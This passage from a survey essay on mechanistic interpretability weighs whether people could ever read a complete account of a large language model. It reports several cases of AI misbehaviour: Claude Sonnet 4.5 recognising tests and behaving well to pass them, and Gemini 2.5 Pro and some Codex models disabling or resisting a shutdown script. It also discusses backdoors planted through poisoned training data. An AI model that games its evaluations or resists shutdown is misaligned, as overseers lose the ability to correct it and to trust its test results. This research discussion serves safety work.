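Kim and colleagues would test what a user has learned by asking them to predict the model's behavior. Suppose a user wants to learn what a model counts as a good answer. After the conversation, the user predicts how the model would rate new answers, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual ratings. Scoring the explanation alone wouldn't measure what the user has learned. But the test is expensive and hard to repeat, because the user's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations are the same. The researchers suggest using language models in place of people for some early tests.

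Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. They also acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation, and that it could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. They think methods that inspect the model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work.

They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it didn't control. This might expose some lies, but only about the parts of the model that the researchers thought to alter.

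### Whether a reader can tell what is missing

In another of Barez's examples, the model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who is coughing and out of breath just after a long flight. The explanation is that the model gave too much weight to the cough and ignored the flight, which might have suggested jet lag. Many doctors would also think of a blood clot in the lung, which the example doesn't mention. They could spot the omission because they already know medicine. Someone reading a summary of a model's internals usually has no independent knowledge of what it should contain.

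A summary can leave people worse off than no summary. Pafla and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI systems when the systems were wrong.

One reply is that readers can check a random sample of the descriptions against the underlying detail. This is a good way to find common errors. But if one description in 10,000 is seriously wrong, 300 random checks have only about a 3 per cent chance of finding an error. A reader would need about 30,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

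Each check also has to go down to activations or experiments, because the detail beneath one summary may just be another summary. If each of six levels has an independent 5 per cent chance of distorting the one below it, about a quarter of the descriptions at the top will contain a distortion. Readers can do better by concentrating their checks on the descriptions that matter most, provided they can tell roughly from the summary which those are.

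Prediction tests avoid some of this work, because the reader doesn't need to know what a correct summary would look like. Pafla and colleagues describe a clinic that refers chest-pain patients to a specialist if their score is at least 2. An abnormal heart trace and a raised level of the protein troponin each add 1 point, and being over 65 adds half a point. A nurse can work out that a 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5, and that a raised troponin result would bring the total to 2.5. A good summary of a language model should likewise let people predict what would happen if they changed one thing.

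The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest a control for such tests: some people should make the same predictions without the summary, since anyone familiar with language models will guess many of them correctly. A summary that passes has still been shown to work only on the kinds of input tested, so it could miss a backdoor.

Developers could also have several AI systems explain the same model and reward each one for finding mistakes in the others' summaries. A system has to find only one serious omission in a summary, and can then show a person which branch of the full account to check. This seems the most promising reply to the problem of omissions, because people would only have to check what the machines find.

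Checking explainers against each other works much less well if they share blind spots. If two explainers each miss one flaw in ten independently, together they will miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. Explainers built from copies of one model, or trained on much the same text, may well make the same mistakes. Comparing methods that work in different ways is safer, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they checked their descriptions against attribution graphs, interventions and training data. If none of the methods finds a flaw, the reader still has to judge how likely they were to find one if it was there.

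## The view that useful understanding does not need a complete account

Most of the proposals so far depend on a person or machine producing a complete or nearly complete account of the model. Other researchers doubt that effort should go into producing one. They would rather use partial understanding to solve particular problems, study models at a coarser level, or understand how training works instead of what it produces.

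### Partial understanding that solves a problem

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In late 2025 the team gave up this aim in favour of work it could test on today's models, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team defends the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, using Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example.

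On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this while understanding very little of the model's internals. The field had worked on sparse autoencoders for years, but these gave the researchers nothing better than the two prompts did.

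The direction might also have represented concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misalignment instead of uncovering it. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. Checking requires learning more about what the direction represents, so deeper understanding would have been useful even in this case.

The team wants researchers to test their work on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. One such task is auditing a model with a planted flaw. A badly chosen task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", might get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

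The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its weights. But when Palisade, another research group, tried the same fix on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models occasionally still resisted shutdown. Nanda's team could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

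*A Pragmatic Vision* gives several reasons why complete reverse-engineering still seems far off. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away. Networks compensate for disabled parts, as a commenter on Gao's essay also noted. Models now work through long conversations and use tools, which adds much more computation to explain. The team pictures a network as some understandable structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that the team is willing to ignore or try to limit the effects of.

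Defenders of complete accounts can reply that a rare harmful mechanism could easily be in the tail that a partial account leaves out. If testers run 10,000 conversations that are a fair sample of real use and see no sabotage, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still sabotage about 30,000 of them. Researchers also can't steer a model against a backdoor they don't suspect.

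In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he can't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees some people want. He and his critics disagree mainly about what to do if such guarantees are out of reach. One commenter on the team's essay preferred research whose success people could recognize in advance, and thought that anything less relied on luck. Another replied that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know beforehand that they would. These positions are compatible, because a method can greatly reduce a risk without telling anyone how much of it remains.

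Other critics worry about what the field would stop learning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it produces understanding. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and they consider that broader understanding necessary for safety. Gao's worry about safety methods that work for unknown reasons also applies here.

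In their pragmatic vision, Nanda's team argues only that a complete account isn't needed. They call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. They take no position on whether people could understand the result.

### Models too complex for a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that researchers want an explanation to describe a huge model in detail and also be short enough for a person to work with, ideally in short-term memory, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model.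 If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be far simpler. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

This is a good argument that no one could hold a whole model in mind, but a paragraph is a very strict limit for an account that people could consult as a reference work. A network can also be much larger than a description of the method it has learned, as with the network that used waves to do modular addition. But a frontier model has absorbed a huge number of separate facts and habits, which may have no similarly short description.

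Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can shorten a description by picking out a model's core features. But they object that this loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that people trying to explain something look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision, but one method's maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another dataset it responded most strongly to different kinds. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs a single task. The components they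 identified explained less of its performance when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with a model's high-level properties, as meteorologists forecast weather without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. They also note that models often keep much the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which they take as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports their approach, since it relied on one direction in the model's activations and no circuit.

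But their point about edge cases also applies to representation engineering. A direction labelled "honesty" is a very short summary, and it may fail on the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers. The comparison with weather has a similar weakness. Forecasters can ignore single molecules because the differences between them average out, whereas a backdoor could depend on a few components that determine the model's output when given the right prompt.

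Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the claim that explanations of complex systems grow too complex to use. He says that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists don't seem discouraged. This is a reason to keep trying to understand models, but biologists have no complete account of any animal either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument from generalisation also gives some hope, though more for understanding general patterns than exceptions.

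Potts thinks most gains in safety have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody identified a circuit responsible for it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

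Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly deny that people could read a complete account. They also doubt that such an account is possible in human terms, because they consider it unproven that AI reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp. And they deny that safety requires a complete account.

### Understanding the program instead of the network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that people are trying to understand the wrong thing. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. It sets out the network's architecture, the training objective, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say nobody they know feels able to grasp how it works.

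Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows how many rules perfect play would take, and any small set of rules would leave out a lot of information about how to play better. They put the number of reasonably likely games of Go at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a fact that ruled out half of them would still leave about 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

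They expect broadly capable systems to be even harder to describe briefly than Go programs, because much of the information in such systems is about peculiarities of the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that can recall them all has to store each one.

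The program that trains a network to play Go might start with random weights, let the network play many games against itself, and adjust the weights to make winning moves more likely. Someone who understands only this program knows why the network plays well and how to adapt the program to another game.

Suppose the network plays in one corner of the board when a professional would have chosen another. "Training made winning moves more likely" is true of every move the network makes, including its blunders, so it doesn't explain this one. Two runs of the program from different random weights might produce networks that play different moves in this position, and the program can't explain the difference because it is the same in both runs. Lillicrap and Kording admit that, apart from pointing to the weights and elementary operations, they can't say how a network chooses one Go move over another.

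The program is also short partly because it leaves out the data. For a language model, the data is a vast amount of text. Someone who understood every line of the training code would still not know whether a few poisoned documents had taught the model to sabotage its user's code. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that reading the training data aloud to a person wouldn't give them a meaningful understanding of the whole. Their approach separates the code people can understand from the data they can't, but a backdoor could easily come from the data.

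Some neuroscientists hope for a useful description of the brain somewhere between single cells and general principles. They take encouragement from physics, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless gas atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated abilities. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

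They do suggest a demanding test for such a description of a network. A good enough description would let people write a strong Go network without training one. Researchers have written curve detectors this way, but those are a very small part of one network.

Lillicrap and Kording accept a trained network's raw weights as, in a sense, a complete account of it. They leave open whether people could ever understand such a network, and suggest that researchers might look for a proof that they can't. They also consider whether only superhuman AI could understand one. They think that knowing how a network learns is far more useful for changing it than having its weights.

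### Laws of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory that goes beyond understanding the code and provides laws that predict what training will do. They call it "learning mechanics". It would describe coarse statistics of a large system, as the physics of gases does, and they would favour accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case.

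Scaling laws are an example. They relate a model's average error to its size, its data or the computation used in training. For size, a typical law has the form

*L*(*N*) ≈ *L*₀ + *A* / *N*^α

where *N* is the number of parameters, *L*₀ is the error that remains however large the model gets, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α were 0.1, doubling the number of parameters would remove about 7 per cent of the error above *L*₀. Researchers can measure α, but no theory yet predicts it reliably for realistic models.

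Another result has already saved engineers work. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, usually has to be smaller in wider networks. Theorists found a way to set up networks that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as width increases, so engineers can find a good rate on a small, cheap network and use it to train a large one.

Simon and colleagues don't want their theory to describe everything, because a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use. But averages are poor evidence about rare events. If a backdoor increased a model's error by 10 units on one prompt in a billion, its average error would rise by 0.00000001, far too little to notice on a scaling curve.

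Proponents of learning mechanics agree that it is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. They therefore regard mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own theory as its physics, and they want the two fields to work together. A theory of training might show when features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and when only a few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders rely on both assumptions, so such a theory would help researchers judge when to trust them.

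Such a theory might also explain why differently trained networks often seem to learn similar internal representations, the universality that Olah hopes for. Simon and colleagues caution that this apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Even if models do represent common concepts similarly, a backdoor planted in one model might have no counterpart in any other.

Learning mechanics doesn't need a complete account of a particular model, and it leaves open whether one is possible or readable. But Simon and colleagues insist that people should be able to read the theory itself, even if AI helps to develop it. They argue that AI safety will require some human oversight, unless people trust AI systems to police themselves.

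## How large a complete account would be

Hendrycks and Hiscott compared a model's terabytes of weights with a one-paragraph explanation. A complete account could be any length between the two, or longer than the weights. Nobody has written such an account for a frontier model, so people estimate its size indirectly, by counting the parts researchers have found so far or by measuring how much information a network can store.

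### Counting features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had a dictionary of about 34 million entries. About 65 per cent of these were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features. *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability*, a commentary on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the number of features detected in this model as 30 million, but that is close to the size of the dictionary with dead entries included.

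All 12 million features come from a single point halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations at that point.

Templeton and colleagues could tell that the dictionary was missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared how often each name appears in text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. A dictionary with *n* live features usually had one for any concept that made up at least 1 in *n* tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

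The model doesn't necessarily have a billion features, because it may represent a rare concept by combining more common ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

The researchers speculate that their rule is connected to Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If a billion features followed this law exactly, the most common million would account for about two thirds of all feature activity. A person could then learn a good deal about how the model handles ordinary text by studying a thousandth of the account. But a feature that recognises the trigger for a backdoor would probably be among the other 999 million.

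Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features and didn't know how they would recognise a full set. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of one, and that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) extracted a dictionary of 16 million entries from one layer of GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of the entries were dead. To see how much the dictionary missed, they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's approximation. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power.

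The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting all the layer's activations to zero. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher warns that such scores make dictionaries seem more complete than they are. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2, but rises to 3 with the dictionary and 13 with zeros. The dictionary has recovered 10/11 of the difference, or 91 per cent, but an increase from 2 to 3 is a severe loss for a good language model. Bushnaq guesses that most dictionaries would score between 1 and 10 per cent if researchers measured them by equivalent computing power. He adds that using several at once, as someone tracing a circuit must, could be even worse.

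Guesses at the total number of features vary widely. A commenter in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* thought 500 million might be reasonable but doubted sparse autoencoders would work at that scale. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

One reason for this wide range is that the number of features depends partly on how finely researchers divide them. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about a million entries, had one feature for San Francisco. That feature split into two in the 4-million dictionary and into eleven in the 34-million dictionary. The splitting has no obvious stopping point. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own entry, which would make the approximation perfect without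 explaining anything.

More features might also fail to complete the account. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for GPT-4, and with 32 features active at a time it comes to roughly

error ≈ 1.5 / *n*^0.16 + 0.20

where *n* is the number of entries and an error of 1 is what someone would get by always guessing the average activation. With 16 million entries, the error is about 0.30. A billion entries would bring it down to 0.25 and a trillion to 0.22, if the formula holds so far beyond the sizes they tested. The last 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues don't know what it consists of, but suggest that the activations may contain noise or some other kind of structure.

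Both models are now several generations old, and larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The count for a current frontier model would probably be higher.

### Counting connections

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of features. If two layers have 12 million features each, there are 144 trillion possible connections between them. With a billion features each, there are 10¹⁸, and a computer that examined a billion connections every second would take about 32 years to examine them all.

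Most of these connections are probably negligible, and few matter at once. If 300 features are active in each layer on some token, only 90,000 pairs between any two layers are active together. But different tokens activate different sets of features, and attention adds connections between tokens, so the graph for a single word of output can have millions of arrows, as Ameisen and colleagues found.

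Some of the connections may not be real. Because of superposition, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of many others. Templeton and colleagues were increasingly concerned that this interference would make circuits hard to understand.

The number of connections also depends on which features researchers put in the dictionary. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about one animal, such as the elephant. Others use one attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies.

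Suppose there is one circuit for each animal and one for each attribute. If the dictionary lists animals, each animal circuit needs only one connection, but the size circuit needs 1,000, because every animal has a size. If the dictionary lists attributes, the size circuit needs one connection and the elephant circuit needs 50. Listing both doesn't help, because the dictionary then divides each activation between the two kinds of feature, so every circuit connects to its own feature and to all the features of the other kind.

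| Dictionary | Connections to animal circuits | Connections to attribute circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals only | 1,000 × 1 | 50 × 1,000 | 51,000 |
| Attributes only | 1,000 × 50 | 50 × 1 | 50,050 |
| Both | 1,000 × 51 | 50 × 1,001 | 101,050 |

An account that described each circuit in its own terms would need just 1,050 connections.

A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units in this example, since the model has no way to represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that some circuits still respond to the elephant direction itself, and that these would be hard to recognise in a diagram made only of attributes. He admits he is guessing that such cases are common. If he is right, much of a network's apparent complexity could come from the dictionary, and researchers might make the account much shorter by finding the circuits first and working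 out the features from them.

### Measuring what a network can store

The second approach starts from the number of bits a network can store in each parameter, so it doesn't require deciding what counts as a feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models on biographies of made-up people. They had picked every fact at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A choice among *D* equally likely options takes log₂ *D* bits. A birth date, for example, has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values (they used 28 days for every month), which makes about 16 bits. Adding the person's birth city, university, subject and employer gives

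16 + 8 + 8 + 7 + 8 = 47 bits

and the city where the person works adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. They therefore needed about two dozen parameters to store these facts about one person, not counting the name.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from favourable conditions, in which each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, their capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although marking the useful text prevented most of this loss. Frontier models train on text of very mixed quality, so they may store much less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

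Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted to separate what a model memorises from the general patterns it learns. A model that can multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen the answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it has memorised anything. The researchers therefore trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much more compactly they could write the strings down with the model's help. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

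Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the digits in a weights file therefore seem to hold no memorised information. The largest model measured had about 7 million parameters, so applying the result to a frontier model means assuming that it holds for networks more than 100,000 times larger.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can retrieve when asked, while Morris and colleagues measured how well it can reproduce random strings, and these measurements need not agree. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers, using a method based on that of Morris and colleagues. That figure is the most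 those models stored in the tests, which may be less than they could have stored. Together, the measurements support a figure of at most a few bits per parameter, but not a universal constant.

### How long it would take to read

Suppose a frontier model has a trillion parameters and stores 2 bits in each. It then holds 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words a year. If each word conveys 10 bits, reading everything the model has stored would take

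(10¹² × 2) / (10 × 30,000,000) ≈ 6,700 years

of full-time work. The reading speed and the 10 bits per word are assumptions, and the second matters more. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and the non-overlapping contents of English textbooks come to 20.5 billion words, and they believe these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is less than 0.7 bits per word, because ordinary prose repeats itself and spends many words on things the reader already knows. An account written as loosely as this would take at least 95,000 years to read.

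Going through features one by one leads to similar numbers. At one minute each, a billion features would take about 8,300 working years.

| What someone reads | Assumed rate | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 bits for each of a trillion parameters | 10 bits per word | 2,700 |
| 2 bits for each | 10 bits per word | 6,700 |
| 3.6 bits for each | 10 bits per word | 12,000 |
| 2 bits for each | 0.7 bits per word | 95,000 |
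| A billion features | 1 minute per feature | 8,300 |
| A trillion features | 1 minute per feature | 8.3 million |

No single person could read an account of any of these lengths, though a community might manage some of them. If 10,000 people divided a billion features, they would finish in ten months, at about the cost of a large scientific project. Somebody would still have to put their findings together. With a trillion features, the same 10,000 people would need more than 800 years. OpenAI's phrase "billions or trillions" therefore includes some accounts that a large organisation could read and others too long for any organisation.

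### Why an explanation could be shorter or longer

An explanation could be longer or shorter than these figures suggest. It could be far shorter partly because, as with Olah's database, nobody needs to read every stored fact to understand how the model works. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. An explanation of such a model could refer to the database instead of listing its facts.

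A general description of how a model looks up facts can replace a list of those facts only if the facts are harmless. If one stored drug dose were dangerously wrong, a description of how the model looks up doses wouldn't reveal the error. Somebody would have to check the doses, although a program could compare most of them with a reliable source.

An explanation could also be much longer than the figures suggest, because a minute per feature is enough to read a label but not to learn what the feature does in combination with others. If each of a billion features had ten important connections, studying them at a minute each would add 83,000 working years.

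The amount of storage something needs is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Storing the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 bits, and anyone can read them in a few seconds. A method for multiplying numbers of any length may not need much more space, but a person takes longer to see why it works. A network that consisted mostly of such methods could be small and still take a very long time to understand.

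### What to measure an explanation against

Researchers often ask how much shorter an explanation is than the thing it explains, rather than how long it is. The obvious baseline is the model's number of weights, and by that measure a feature dictionary may be no shorter than the model. A billion features, each with a direction stored as 10,000 numbers, would take up 10 trillion numbers, ten times as many as a trillion-parameter model has.

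In one online discussion, a researcher asked in what sense sparse autoencoders give short explanations. They considered several measures, including the number of connections in a circuit that approximates the network, and found it very unclear that sparse autoencoders did better than the original network on any of them. Another participant discussed the length of a "description" instead, because an explanation also has to include what the mathematics means.

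Bushnaq thinks such arguments about length are premature. In another shortform post, he says he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the same way that a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to learn how a combustion engine works, and a blueprint of every plate and cable would be little help, whatever its length. Bushnaq would most like a sketch of a program that can talk and that he could write himself, without training a network.

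Some readers doubted that such a simple account exists. One thought that any short sketch would probably be disappointing, and that the only really illuminating explanation might be tremendously complex. Another guessed that translating a tiny language model that writes children's stories into ordinary code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled program. One of these models has 21 million parameters and could store about 9 megabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. If the guess is right, the code would be larger than everything the model could have memorised.

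A researcher who had worked on compact proofs replied that people should measure an explanation against the length of the trace of the network's computation, rather than the length of its weights. The trace is a record of every step the network takes when it runs on all of its training data. The researcher compared the weights to a program's source code, which someone can shorten without making it any easier to see why the program behaves as it does. In this view, understanding comes from shortening the reasons for the behaviour. The compact proofs did this by shortening the brute-force calculation, not the list of weights.

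The same researcher applied this to the Corolla. If the scholar already knew that a spark can jump a small gap between pieces of metal, and that petrol ignites and expands, a complete frame-by-frame description of the car's motion would eventually convince him that it can move. The only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole explanation in his head at once. For neural networks, the equivalent basic facts are the elementary operations of arithmetic, which people already know.

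Whether an explanation seems short depends heavily on whether it is compared with the weights or the trace. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. If each token uses every parameter once, the trace has at least 1.2 × 10²³ steps, or 15 trillion for each weight. An explanation 1,000 times longer than the weights would look like a failure compared with them, but it would still be about 15 billion times shorter than the trace.

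The trace seems the better measure of how much an explanation achieves, because someone who has only the weights still has to work out every output. However, the trace covers only the training data, so an explanation could greatly shorten the trace and still miss a backdoor.

Even a very large reduction can leave far too much for a person to read. If this trace were a billion times shorter, it would still have 120 trillion steps, which would take a billion working years to read at one step a minute. To finish in a 40-year career, a person would need a version about 25 million billion times shorter than the original.

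## How far trained networks can be compressed into explanations

Nobody knows whether a reduction of that size is possible for a frontier model, but researchers have tried to explain some very small networks completely. A few turned out to have descriptions far shorter than their weights. Researchers have not yet managed to fully explain others, even though these have only a few hundred parameters.

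### Modular addition

The best-known success is with the kind of network described in section 1, which adds numbers using waves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights to add numbers that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, which it soon memorised while still doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

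Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm from the trained network:

1. Turn the inputs *a* and *b* into the angles *w*ₖ*a* and *w*ₖ*b*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, and represent each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine these with trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.
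4. Do this for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add up the scores.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one 5.

The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies instead. A few lines of trigonometry and five whole numbers therefore seemed to describe everything useful in the network's 225,000 weights, and the researchers said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm.

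Later researchers found gaps in this account. For example, it did not explain how the MLP layer, which holds more than half of the weights, produces the right sines and cosines. Yip and colleagues used the integral from section 4 to explain this for a closely related network. They also explained why such layers are hard to describe briefly. If a network multiplies its input by ten matrices in a row, each with a million entries, a single matrix with a million entries can replace all ten. If a ReLU follows each multiplication, a single matrix can no longer replace them, and a description may need all ten million entries.

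Researchers also disagreed about which algorithm the networks use. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues claimed that networks with different kinds of attention learn different methods, which they named the clock and the pizza. Both methods place *a* and *b* on a circle. The clock adds their angles, which gives another point on the circle. The pizza takes the midpoint between them, which lies in the right direction but gets closer to the centre as *a* and *b* get further apart. If they are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and gives no direction.

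Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the trained networks from the 2023 study all learned the same algorithm. They downloaded those networks and examined all the neurons for one frequency together, instead of one at a time. The inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc in the supposed clock networks as in the pizza networks. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

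A pizza network's outputs can still look like a clock network's. Yip and colleagues traced this to extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones, which compensate when the midpoint falls near the centre. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes networks that score between 0.976 and 0.990 on a test from the 2023 study, where a score below 0.6 indicates a pizza network. But the test is based on outputs, so it may not settle how the networks work internally.

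The usual measure of fit doesn't show which algorithm a network uses either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that a set of waves suited to the clock explains 81 per cent of the variance in an artificial pizza, and that a set suited to the pizza explains the same share in an artificial clock. Building a working network by hand isn't enough either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three different designs, made from square waves, cosine waves or a mixture, all approach perfect accuracy as the network gets wider.

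### Ten parameters and forty bits

These disagreements lasted so long partly because nobody had agreed on what counts as a full explanation. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, proposes a standard and a set of networks to try it on, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

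These networks read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each:

*h*(new) = ReLU(*W* *h*(old) + *u* *x*)

Here *x* is the next number, *h* the activations of the hidden neurons, *W* the weights between those neurons, and *u* the weights from the input to them. After the last number, another matrix turns *h* into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

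For ARC, explaining such a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights. It judges the result by surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation's own checks + surprise that remains once the explanation is given

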